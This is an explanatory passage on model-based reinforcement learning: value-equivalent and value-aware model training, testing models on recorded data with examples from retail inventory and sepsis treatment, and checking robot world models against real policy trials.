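Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose fitting the model to the calculations a planner will do with it. A common step in planning is the Bellman update. It takes a guess v at the value of every state and replaces it with

new v(s) = expected [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same answer from either model.

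This leaves much of the model undetermined. With 100 states and two actions, a full transition function has 19,800 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for ten different functions under both actions can leave as many as 18,000 of them free. Each additional independent function reduces that number, until only the true model remains.

The freedom to ignore details that don't affect value is most useful when the model is too small to represent everything. Suppose a model can track either the weather or last week's price, and the weather doesn't affect sales. If the weather accounts for more of the variation in the records, training for likelihood will favor the weather. Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can miss a value equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared it with value equivalent training on cartpole and two small grid games, using data from random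 actions. Value equivalent training gave better policies at every model size, and its advantage was greatest for the smallest models. They count MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, as an application of value equivalence, because its model must predict rewards, values and moves but not the board.

In practice, developers replace the usual training loss with a value-aware one. For each recorded transition, the simplest version is

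(expected V of the model's next state − V of the real next state)²

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the common practice of estimating the first term from a single random draw. Suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. A perfect model also draws 0 or 100, and its average loss is 5,000. A model that always predicts a state worth 30 has an average loss of 2,900, so training selects it over the perfect model, although the correct average is 50. The paper's correction subtracts the variance of the model's draws, which lowers the perfect model's loss to 2,500 and leaves the other at 2,900.

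In simulated control tasks, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style method with a humanoid but made less difference with a dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit, as it did in the Doom experiment.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) identifies four approaches in 46 papers, of which value equivalence is the most common. Distribution correction reweights training data from the model or an outdated policy. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the program being trained, so developers can adjust the model directly to increase the reward. Control-as-inference treats reward as evidence that a sequence of steps solves the task,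 and derives a single training objective for the model and the policy.

The method of Eysenbach and colleagues belongs to this last group and makes the model deliberately optimistic. In its ideal form, the model multiplies the real probability of each sequence of steps by the sequence's total reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two sequences are equally likely in the world and earn 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25 and 75 percent, so its average reward is 2.5, compared with 2 in the world. To keep the policy from exploiting the model, the training objective uses the logarithm of the reward and penalizes the policy for transitions that are unlikely in the world. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this objective never overstates the logarithm of the policy's real value, provided that the classifier estimating the penalty is accurate.

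### Objections to training for decisions

The most basic difficulty is that V* is unknown, since planning is meant to find the best policy. Early value-aware methods guarded against the worst possible value function, which made training hard. Later ones use the agent's latest estimate, which can be very wrong at the start. Wei and colleagues describe a 2022 method that reduces this problem by weighting each error in the predicted state by how steeply the estimated value changes there. It did better than likelihood training when the network was small or the state contained irrelevant information, but otherwise the two performed similarly.

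Another method in their survey trains the model to predict how the policy should change. On a task with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, it learned more slowly than likelihood training and ended up with a worse policy. One would expect this from Anand and colleagues' analysis, because an ordinary model of the mean is already good enough for this task. When irrelevant variables were added to the state, the method did substantially better than likelihood training, but this advantage didn't carry over to harder simulated robots.

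Many current systems therefore train the model with both value-aware and prediction losses. Voelcker and colleagues found that without an additional prediction loss, their value-aware loss was stable but the humanoid learned almost nothing. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) stays closer to ordinary prediction, using no value function and fitting the model with losses designed for rollouts of many steps.

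A model trained for one reward may also be unsuitable for another. If the battery's owner later wants to reduce wear, a model trained only for trading profit may not predict how often the battery charges and discharges. Value equivalence gives no guarantee for value functions outside the chosen set. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) takes reward-specific training further and recommends predicting which option will score best without simulating the steps in between. It proves that simulating the whole run to estimate a score adds an error term that grows with the horizon. But such a predictor would need retraining whenever the scoring changed.

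A model of the dynamics can be easier to reuse. *Precision at Speed* (2026) trained three models of a hydraulic excavator, each on an hour of data collected under a different objective, and tested every model under all three. On ordinary targets, the excavator followed the intended path to within about a centimeter on average in all nine combinations. However, the objectives were similar, since all three involved following a path.

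Training without rewards can also discard information that a later task needs. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested several methods that learn a compressed state without rewards. None of them kept a feature of the environment that mattered for the task but that the agent couldn't influence, while a version trained with rewards did. Training on many rewards may be a compromise. Wei and colleagues trained an agent on 80 tasks to predict values, rewards and states. They report that after further training on new tasks, it did almost twice as well as an agent that started from scratch.

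Finally, a model is harder to check when its predictions are not meant to be true. In another version of the battery example, the owner wants to keep the charge near one half and pays for every trade. Anand and colleagues computed models that meet their condition for three values of Δ. With Δ = 0.10, the predicted charge jumps abruptly at some points, and with Δ = 0.15, the model has no prediction at some points. With Δ = 0.11, the prediction is continuous but curved, while the real average is a straight line. An engineer who compared these predictions with the meter would reject all three models, and would find it hard to tell a useful distortion from a real mistake.

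Allowing only predictions that could actually occur is a partial remedy. Anand and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, some model meets their condition with Δ = 0 if V* is continuous and the possible next states have no gaps between them. They recommend fitting a model to data first and then adjusting it for the decision. The fitted model also gives engineers an ordinary forecast to compare with the adjusted one.

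## Testing a model on recorded data

Before a shop adopts a new price or a hospital changes a dose, an analyst can test the model on existing records. Such tests are inexpensive and put no customer or patient at risk. But the records were collected under the old policy, so they contain little evidence about situations that only the new policy would create.

### Predicting records the model has not seen

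The standard check is to fit the model to some of the records and measure its one-step error on the rest. Suppose the shop's analyst fits the memoryless model to the first 80 weeks and tests it on the last 20. Every ten-week cycle is the same, so the model again predicts 160 units for a sale week and 95.6 for a full-price week. Its average error is about 7 units on both sets of weeks. The test shows that the model hasn't overfitted, but it can't show that last week's price is missing from the model, because the held-out weeks follow the old calendar too.

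Longer rollouts can reveal errors that build up. The analyst starts the model in a recorded state, feeds it the prices the shop charged, and compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the analyst predicts the shop's stock over a cycle that begins with a sale. The model is right in the first week, but in the second it predicts 35.6 sales too many, so its stock figure is 35.6 units too low. It then predicts 4.4 sales too few every week, and by the tenth week its stock figure is exactly right. An analyst who checks only the final stock will therefore miss the jump in error after the sale, which weekly comparisons would reveal.

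This kind of rollout still uses recorded prices, so it never includes two sale weeks in a row. It can reveal errors that accumulate under the old policy, but the new policy may cause different ones.

### Residuals and omitted variables

A residual is the actual result minus the prediction. The table groups the shop's residuals by the previous week's price, which is not an input to the model.

| Last week's price | This week's price | Number of weeks | Average residual |
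|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 80 | +4.4 units |
| $10 | $7 | 10 | 0 |
| $7 | $10 | 10 | −35.6 units |

The residuals average zero at both prices when plotted against this week's price, because the model predicts the average sales at each price. A plot against the model's own predictions hides the fault in the same way. A plot against last week's price shows it clearly, with residuals averaging about +4 units after a full-price week and −35.6 after a sale. Even if other factors gave weekly sales a standard deviation of 20 units, the average of ten residuals would have a standard error of only about 6 units, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the −35.6.

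The test works only for variables that someone recorded and thought to check. It also fails when the omitted variable always changes together with one in the model. For example, if the manager held sales in every holiday week and in no other week, the residuals would average zero in both kinds of week.

A stricter split holds out the periods most like the new policy. For a permanent sale, the closest match in the shop's records is the ten weeks that follow a sale, when customers already have the product at home. A memoryless model fitted to the other 90 weeks predicts 100 units at full price. It fits those 90 weeks perfectly, but its error in the held-out weeks is 40 units.

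No way of splitting the recorded data can test a model's predictions for situations that the records don't contain. Two models that include last week's price, one predicting sales of 120 units for a repeated sale and the other 160, get the same score on every test described so far, although they lead to opposite policies.

Such a guess can determine the policy, yet analysts may not notice it because some methods fill gaps in the data automatically. Luo and colleagues describe a standard way to build a transition table by counting. If an action never occurs in some state, the method assumes that the action is equally likely to lead to any state and earns the lowest possible reward. R-MAX, an algorithm designed to explore, instead assumes the highest possible reward until the agent has tried the action often enough.

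### Testing the recommended price

A model can also fail a test of fit because of errors that don't matter to the decision. Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi (2010), in *Testing the Validity of a Demand Model*, propose a test of whether a model's errors cost money at the price it recommends. They consider a seller who quotes a price x to each customer, who accepts or refuses:

profit per customer = (x − unit cost) × probability of buying at x

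In the paper's illustration, the best price is $5, but a misspecified demand model recommends $6. A test of fit compares predicted and actual demand at all prices, whereas the paper's test compares only the real profits at $6 and $5.

The seller doesn't know the real profits, so the test estimates them from the records in four steps:

1. Fit the demand model and find the price that maximizes profit under it.
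2. Estimate the profit at each price without the model, by averaging the recorded profits from customers who saw similar prices.
3. Find the highest point of this estimated profit curve, and subtract the curve's height at the model's recommended price.
4. Reject the model if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, which the researchers judge by resampling the records.

The test needs a larger difference to reject a model when purchases are noisy, when few customers saw prices near the best one, or when the profit curve is nearly flat at its peak. It also needs a lot of data, and by the paper's formula, detecting a loss half as large takes three to four times as many customers.

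In simulations with 500 customers, Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi fitted an exponential demand curve to customers whose demand followed a logit curve. In one setting, the wrong curve led to almost the right price. The test of fit rejected it in 98.6 percent of runs, but the profit test rejected it in only 12.8 percent. In another setting, the wrong curve lost more profit, and the profit test rejected it in 91.4 percent of runs. The profit test also rejected a correct model in 8.2 percent of runs, more than the intended 5 percent.

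The researchers then applied both tests to an online car lender's records from December 2003 to December 2004. Each customer was offered an interest rate and had 30 days to accept it. The researchers took the used-car loans, grouped customers by credit score and loan length, and fitted a logit model to each group in each half of the year. The table gives the results for the four largest samples. A p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the model meets the test's standard. They rejected the model when the p-value was below 5 percent.

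| Credit score | Half-year | Customers | p-value, test of fit | p-value, profit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 691–715 | First | 1,528 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 691–715 | Second | 1,552 | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| 716–740 | First | 1,141 | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| 716–740 | Second | 1,261 | 3.2% | 59.7% |

The logit model failed the test of fit in all four samples but failed the profit test in only one. It passed both tests in four smaller samples of 269 to 352 customers, probably because they contained too little data to reject it. Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi stress that passing the profit test means only that the data can't distinguish the model's profit from the best possible profit, not that the model or the price is right. They also had to leave out the risk that borrowers would default, and they assumed that the lender's funds cost 2 percent.

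The test requires past prices to vary enough to show where profit peaks, and it applies to a seller looking for one fixed price. The researchers suggest an ordinary test of fit may be more suitable when the best price changes over time. The profit test can mislead in such a case. In the example shop, sale weeks earned more on average than full-price weeks, so the test estimates that a sale is best, which agrees with the memoryless model. The estimated loss is therefore zero and the model passes, even though the records contain no repeated sales.

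### Replaying recorded demand

An analyst can sometimes test a new policy without a demand model. For example, a retailer might decide how many units to order each week but not what price to charge. If the size of the order doesn't affect how many units customers want, the analyst can replay the recorded demand under any ordering policy.

Suppose customers wanted 30, 50 and 20 units in three successive weeks. The product costs $6 and sells for $10, orders arrive immediately, and the shelf starts empty. If the retailer orders 40 units every week, it meets all the demand, because the ten units left over from the first week cover the extra demand in the second. It takes in $1,000 and spends $720, for a profit of $280. If it orders 30 every week, it sells 30, 30 and 20, for a profit of $260. To compare the two policies, the analyst needs only the recorded demand and some arithmetic.

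In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a simulator from Amazon's records. They treat demand, prices, costs and delivery times as exogenous, meaning that the retailer's orders don't affect them. They count prices as exogenous because Amazon often changes them to match competitors. The orders affect only the stock, which changes by a known rule.

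Under these assumptions, the same records can test a very large number of policies. Madeka and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a policy's average reward in the replay and its expected real reward. With N candidate policies, M products and T weeks, the following holds for all the policies at once with 95 percent confidence:

error per product ≤ T × (highest weekly reward − lowest weekly reward) × √(ln(40N) / 2M)

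With 80,000 products, the square root is about 0.010 for a million policies and about 0.012 for a billion, so a much larger search hardly weakens the guarantee. The bound limits the optimizer's curse, but it assumes that products are independent, and a holiday or a recession can change demand for thousands of them together. Weekly rewards can also have a very wide range, because a few products sell far more than the rest. An error of 1 percent of that range could be large compared with what a typical product earns.

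The recorded sales also need correcting for stockouts. Amazon can see how many people viewed a product's page while it was unavailable. The simulator therefore uses

corrected demand = units sold while in stock + purchase rate × page views while out of stock

If 5 percent of views normally lead to a purchase and 400 views came during a stockout, the correction adds 20 units. This is still an estimate, because a customer who checks the page three times counts as three views, and someone who sees in the search results that the product is unavailable may never open its page.

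Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network to choose inventory orders using 104 weeks of data and tested it on the last 19 weeks. In this test on recorded data, it earned 79 percent of what a planner who knew the future would have earned. A standard policy that balances the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock earned 65 percent, and a simple adjustment raised that to 74 percent. They then ran a 26-week real-world trial, randomly assigning 10,000 products to the new policy or the existing system. The new policy reduced stock by 12 percent, give or take 6, without a significant change in revenue.

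### Adding a model of deliveries

In the simulator, vendors always delivered everything Amazon ordered. A real vendor may run short or send an order in several shipments. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences could make comparisons between policies meaningless. For example, a policy that always orders extra might do better in practice because it has spare stock when a delivery falls short.

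*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) added a neural network that predicts the whole sequence of deliveries from the size of the order and other information. For example, if Amazon orders 100 units from a vendor that has only 75, 45 might arrive next week and 30 the week after. Demand still comes from the records, but the transition function now has a learned part that a policy could exploit.

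The researchers fitted this network to orders placed before February 2019, then tested it on other orders from the same period and on orders from the following year. Its predictions of timing were accurate. In the later year, orders with a predicted chance of about 25 percent of being complete by a certain date were complete by then 24 percent of the time. Its predictions of quantity were worse. When the researchers regressed the amount that had arrived after two weeks on the predicted amount, the slope was 1.15, compared with an ideal of 1. They also plotted residuals against predictions, but this check can miss an omitted variable, as the shop example showed.

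Andaz and colleagues then used data from a real trial to check whether the network still worked under a new ordering policy. They found no significant difference in its accuracy between products under the new policy and products under the old one. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the researchers had chosen a policy that they expected to hold about as much stock as the old one, and its total orders were not significantly different. The estimates were also imprecise. For deliveries one week after an order, the confidence interval for the difference in calibration ran from −8 to +11 percent.

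The table shows the results of Amazon's three trials against its existing system.

| Trial | Simulator used for training | Reward | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes full deliveries | No significant change | −15.2% | No significant change |
| 2 | Includes delivery model | +3.5% | +11.1% | +3.4% |
| 3 | Includes delivery model | +2.7% | +3.3% | +1.8% |

Trial 1 is the trial Madeka and colleagues reported. The later paper gives a larger reduction in stock for it, but the difference is within the earlier margin of error. When Andaz and colleagues ran the same policies on the trial's data in the newer simulator, the confidence interval for the simulated change in stock included the real change.

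Trials 2 and 3 show that a policy trained largely on replayed demand can earn more in practice. But the gains were much smaller than in the simulator, where the policy trained with the delivery model earned about 18 percent more than a standard policy. The simulated test used different data and a different comparison policy, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error directly. The policy also had an advantage in that test, because the researchers trained and tested it with the same delivery model.

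### When replay fails

Replay doesn't work for the example shop because its prices affect demand. The general notation in the guide *Modeling uncertainty* covers this case by letting new information, such as demand, depend on the current state and the decision.

A retailer that chooses only its orders may still influence demand. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 to 23 percent of customers were willing to delay a purchase when a product was out of stock, but their simulator treats all unmet demand as lost. If some of those customers return the next week, a larger order this week would have reduced next week's demand, so the recorded figures no longer apply. Demand can also depend on past sales, as in Gundem and Qi's grocery example.

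*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) considers a further problem, which arises when a retailer has to choose how much stock to hold in each region. The recorded demand may still be usable under a new policy, but the warehouse that fills each order depends on where the stock is. The new policy could put most of it in New York when the old one had spread it across the country. The retailer could run its real fulfilment software on the new stock levels, but this takes too much time and computing power for the billions of simulated steps that training requires. The paper therefore calls for a fast simulator that remains accurate in situations the old policy never produced.

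Other retailers and researchers use replay. *ORPR* (2025) describes a simulator that replays historical demand and includes practical limits such as minimum order quantities. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) uses replay to study how the orders from a fixed policy would respond to different capacity controls.

*DeepStock* (2026) reports that developers at Alibaba trained an ordering policy, using inferred demand wherever stock had run out, and then piloted it with real customers on 10 percent of the imported products on its Tmall site. The developers chose products whose inventory was in bad shape, so the results may not apply to the rest. The inventory of such products also tends to improve without any change of policy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the new policy's effect.

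### Reweighting recorded decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from decisions made under an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a sequence is the product, over all its steps, of

probability of the action under the new policy / probability of the action under the old policy

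Suppose the shop had chosen its price at random every week, with a 10 percent chance of a sale. To evaluate a permanent sale over three weeks, the analyst would give a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to every run of three sale weeks and zero to every other three-week run. The weighted average would include the dip in repeat sales even if the analyst didn't know that customers stock up, because the method doesn't need a transition function, so it can independently check a model.

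But only one three-week sequence in a thousand would count. Analysts measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate of the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The table shows the average share of records that would remain if the shop had randomized its prices this way. The new policies also choose prices at random, but with a higher chance of a sale.

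| Chance of a sale under the new policy | Over 10 weeks | Over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76% | 24% |
| 50% | 1 in 27,000 | Effectively none |

In the shop's real records, the old policy never repeated a sale, so the weight is undefined and the method can't evaluate a permanent sale at all.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences, which makes the estimates vary less but adds some bias. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson’s disease using reinforcement learning* applies the weights step by step and describes this version as the most practical of these methods because its estimates vary least. Medical studies also have to estimate the old policy's probabilities, since doctors don't choose treatments by a known random rule.

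The loss of data can be severe in practice. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated a policy for giving a sedative to intensive-care patients. The policy differed so much from what doctors had done that the effective sample was 3 of 2,531 patients in the main dataset and 8 of 274 in a second. The researchers concluded that these samples were too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

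Off-policy evaluation can even make a dangerous policy look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of never treating critically ill patients who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors nearly always treat such patients, so the records of those who died have weights close to zero under the no-treatment policy. The deaths therefore barely affect the estimate, and the policy gets a high value. The paper also cites earlier research arguing that every method of off-policy evaluation is unreliable for sepsis and may fail to distinguish obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

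### The AI Clinician and confounding

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. They then built a transition table by counting the transitions in the records and optimized the policy with dynamic programming, as Simester and colleagues did for the catalogue company. They used weighted importance sampling to compare the learned policy with the doctors' decisions.

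A table of this kind has 18,750 state-action pairs, and many of them combine a state with an action that doctors would rarely choose in it. Patients in the same state also differ in ways that the table can't represent. If doctors respond to those differences, the records are confounded, and a larger dataset wouldn't fix that.

Suppose a group of patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are much sicker. The doctors give a strong drug only to the sicker half. The real death rates are as follows.

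| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick patients | 10% | 10% |
| Sicker patients | 50% | 40% |

The drug helps the sicker patients and makes no difference to the others. But in the records, 40 percent of the patients who received it died, compared with 10 percent of those who didn't. A transition table built from these records predicts that withholding the drug from everyone would reduce the death rate to 10 percent. Withholding it would actually raise the death rate from 25 percent under the doctors' policy to 30 percent.

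Testing the table on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because their doctors would make the same choices and the table would predict their outcomes well. Importance sampling also fails, because the records make it appear that each patient had a 50 percent chance of going without the drug. Everyone who went without it therefore gets the same weight, and the estimated death rate is again 10 percent. Residuals could help only if someone had recorded what the doctors saw.

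*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of such systems, says that reinforcement learning from hospital records assumes there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true." Its example of something the records leave out is a clinician's overall impression of a patient. The review recommends treating most of the systems' outputs as hypotheses rather than prescriptions, and testing the systems on new patients, with safety as a main measure, before doctors use them to guide treatment.

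## Comparing policies in the model and in the world

The most direct test of faithfulness is to run several policies in both the model and the world and compare their scores. Unlike a test on recorded data, this covers the situations each policy leads to. Because it requires real trials, a developer might test only a few policies this way and, if the model does well, use the model alone to screen later ones. Much of the recent work comes from robotics, where each trial occupies a robot and someone has to reset the objects.

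### Measuring agreement

Suppose a developer has three policies for stacking dishes and measures how often each one succeeds.

| Policy | Success in the world | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 10% | 20% |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. If x is a policy's real score, y its score in the model, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

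r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear relationship. Here r is 0.96, yet the model ranks B above A, so a developer who trusted it would deploy a policy whose success rate is 10 points lower. The correlation is high because policy C is far worse than the others in both columns, and without C, r would be −1.

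Correlation also doesn't measure errors that all policies share. If a model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation r is still 1. Such a model is faithful, and a developer can safely use it to choose between policies, but it would mislead them about whether the best policy is good enough to use. Researchers therefore often report the mean absolute error as well, which is 20 points in this example.

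Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. It is 0.5 here, and it would still be 0.5 if A and B differed by only one point in the world. A measure called MMRV, for mean maximum rank violation, takes the size of the real difference into account. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, compute it in three steps:

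1. For each pair of policies that the model misorders, record the difference between their real success rates.
2. For each policy, keep the largest of these differences, or zero if there are none.
3. Average the results over all policies.

In the example, this gives (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067. If the real success rates of A and B were 80 and 79 percent, MMRV would fall to 0.007. MMRV is therefore the closest of these measures to the definition of a faithful model, under which small misorderings are acceptable.

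Noise in the trials affects all of these measures. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With that much noise, even a perfect model would appear to misrank policies of similar quality.

### Policies that react to the model

A closed-loop test begins with a real camera image. The policy chooses a short sequence of movements, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements based on those images. At the end, a person or a program checks the generated video to determine whether the robot completed the task.

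*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with three policies on four tasks. The real success rates come from 200 attempts on a physical robot, or about 17 for each pair of policy and task. In the model, a task took about 25 rounds of action and response.

Many robot policies need the robot's joint positions as well as camera images. A simple world model can return the last command as the robot's position, but this is wrong whenever the arm falls short of the commanded position. ProWorld predicts the robot's position together with the video and gives both to the policy. The table compares it with two other world models.

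| World model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With only twelve pairs, the correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and from 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos 3 Nano. Even these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but the pairs share policies and tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the same robot and tasks. They don't describe doing the same for the other two models, so the fine-tuning may explain part of the difference in correlation.

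Pooling several tasks can also raise the correlation. Suppose every policy succeeds about 90 percent of the time on one task and about 20 percent on another. A model that predicted those rates for every policy would have a high correlation over the pooled results, but it couldn't help a developer choose between policies. For that choice, the ranking within each task matters more.

The same researchers tested two other policies on six harder tasks, including sweeping and tying a knot. Most of these took more than 80 rounds, so the model had more time to drift. People judged the generated videos, and the model's success rates again followed the real ones. But each task had only two policies, so there was only one pair to rank.

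*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger set of 18 policies. Some were built from scratch and others from a general-purpose policy, using human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so the policies had a wide range of success rates and failed in different ways. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 in the model, and the Pearson correlation between real and model success rates was 0.88. For several policies, the paper also compared the kinds of failure, such as missed grasps and slips, and found that the model produced them in roughly the right proportions. This check is useful because a model can match the real success rate while producing the wrong kinds of failure.

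### Replayed actions and simulated ground truth

Other researchers record the actions a policy took in a real attempt and give them to the model, which predicts a video of the result. This tests whether the model correctly predicts the effects of those actions, but the policy can't respond to the model's mistakes.

Suppose the model draws a cup two centimeters to the left of its real position. In a replay, the gripper closes at the real position and misses the cup in the video. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on the generated image, so it reaches for the misplaced cup and may succeed. Closed-loop tests can also make errors worse, because one bad image can lead to an action that the policy would not have taken in the world.

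Recorded actions can also reveal the outcome. A robot that has dropped a cup may reach down again, so its later movements hint that the grasp failed. Checking a model by replay also requires the actions from a real run, so the developer still has to run the trials.

Tu and colleagues used replay to test their world model, HF-WM, on six policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of general-purpose policies on real robots. The Pearson correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.983, and the mean absolute error was 2.4 points. All six policies had attempted the same 90 sessions, so differences in task difficulty can't account for the correlation. The MMRV of 0.002 comes from a single pair of policies, which the model scored equally although one had succeeded in one more session.

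However, people labelled the real attempts, while GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, labelled the generated videos, so the result tests the world model and GPT-5 together. A strict judge could hide the errors of a world model that shows too many successes. Yin and colleagues found a similar kind of model less reliable for rewarding policies during training than a simpler measure of progress.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also replays actions, but compares the videos with a physics simulator instead of a real robot. A simulator can restore exactly the same starting scene for every policy and determine the outcome by a fixed rule. But the simulator is itself a model, so agreement with it doesn't establish agreement with the world.

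Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block from one hand to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy attempted each task from ten starting scenes at each of two levels of visual difficulty, for a total of 240 episodes. Annotators who didn't know which model had produced a video judged whether it showed success.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
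|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Mean absolute error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | 0.96 |

DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its two kinds of error nearly cancel, like the errors in the shop's revenue under the old calendar. It still gets the outcome wrong in 23 of the 240 episodes. DreamTrue had trained on recordings from this simulator, which may have given it an advantage.

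The table below sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | How the policy acts | Compared with | Sample | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Closed loop | Real robot | 12 policy-task pairs, 200 real attempts | 0.95 |
| Yin and colleagues | Closed loop | Real robot | 18 policies, 20 real attempts each | 0.88 |
| Tu and colleagues | Replayed actions | Real robot | 6 policies, 90 real sessions each | 0.98 |
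| Li and colleagues | Replayed actions | Physics simulator | 24 combinations, 10 episodes each | 0.96 |

These correlations don't rank the four models, because the tests differ too much. Ctrl-World was tested in two of the studies, and its correlation was 0.33 in the closed-loop test on a real robot but 0.86 in the replay test against a simulator. The robots, tasks and policies also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of replay. But it shows that a model's correlation on one test may not hold on another.

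### Failures that the model shows as successes

Robot world models often show a robot succeeding where the real attempt fails. For instance, the gripper in the model may close beside a carrot, but the carrot still rises with it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common error in models trained on human demonstrations.

The likely cause is the training data. People record demonstrations to teach robots how to do a task, so nearly all the demonstrations succeed. In them, an object almost always rises after the gripper closes near it, so the model learns to predict that the object will rise whether or not the gripper is holding it. The data lacks failed grasps, just as the shop's records lacked repeated sales.

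This bias raises the scores of weak policies most, because they have the most failures for the model to misreport as successes. But some of that increase would occur without any bias. If a model misreported 15 percent of both successes and failures, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time would score 22 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score 78 percent. To establish a bias toward success, one has to compare the two error rates.

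Wang and colleagues trained one version of ProWorld with simulated failures and one without, and fitted a straight line to each version's scores. The table gives the scores on those lines, which allow a rough comparison.

| Real success rate | Score without failure data | Score with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

If the error rates are the same for all policies and tasks, the version without failure data turns about 18 percent of failures into successes but only 6 percent of successes into failures. With failure data, the figures are 11 and 7 percent, so most of the bias is gone. Yet the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so a developer who looked only at the correlation would have missed most of the improvement.

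The evidence from DreamTrue's simulator test is weaker. Ctrl-World turned 18 percent of failures into successes and 14 percent of successes into failures, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

One way to give a model more failures to learn from is to simulate them. ProWorld took successful attempts from a physics simulator and replayed them there with the arm slightly displaced, so that the gripper missed, and the simulator computed what happened to the object. These simulated failures made up 10 percent of the data used to adapt the model to the target robot and its tasks, and they improved predictions for the real robot.

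Yin and colleagues built a system in which a real robot could play without supervision for up to eight hours. One program proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as moving a block onto a cube, and a general-purpose policy attempted them, often clumsily. They compared a model trained on six hours of this play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. On a standard measure of visual error, the play-trained model did 2 percent better on videos of successful attempts and about 18 percent better on missed grasps.

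Variety alone wasn't enough, however. The researchers also asked people to operate the robot without a set task. The model trained on those recordings was the worst at predicting success rates and often produced blurry images. Yin and colleagues suspect that people move the robot too differently from the way policies do.

To teach a world model about failures, HF-WM and DreamTrue alter the actions from successful attempts, for example by moving the arm off target or opening the gripper too early. No recordings show what these altered actions would have caused, so the world model generates several videos and learns from programs that score them. DreamTrue's scoring program learned from human annotations of defects, such as an object that floats or disappears. In tests with altered actions, people found faulty interactions in 48 percent of the world model's videos before it learned from the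 scores and in 6 percent afterwards.

When Tu and colleagues rewarded HF-WM only for physical plausibility, it tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or movements that contradicted the robot's actions. Adding a reward for following the actions prevented this. But a plausible video can still be wrong. For example, a cup rising in a loose grip may look fine even if the real cup would have slipped. Neither study reports its policy comparison for a version without the failure training, so it is unknown how much that training contributed to the high correlations.

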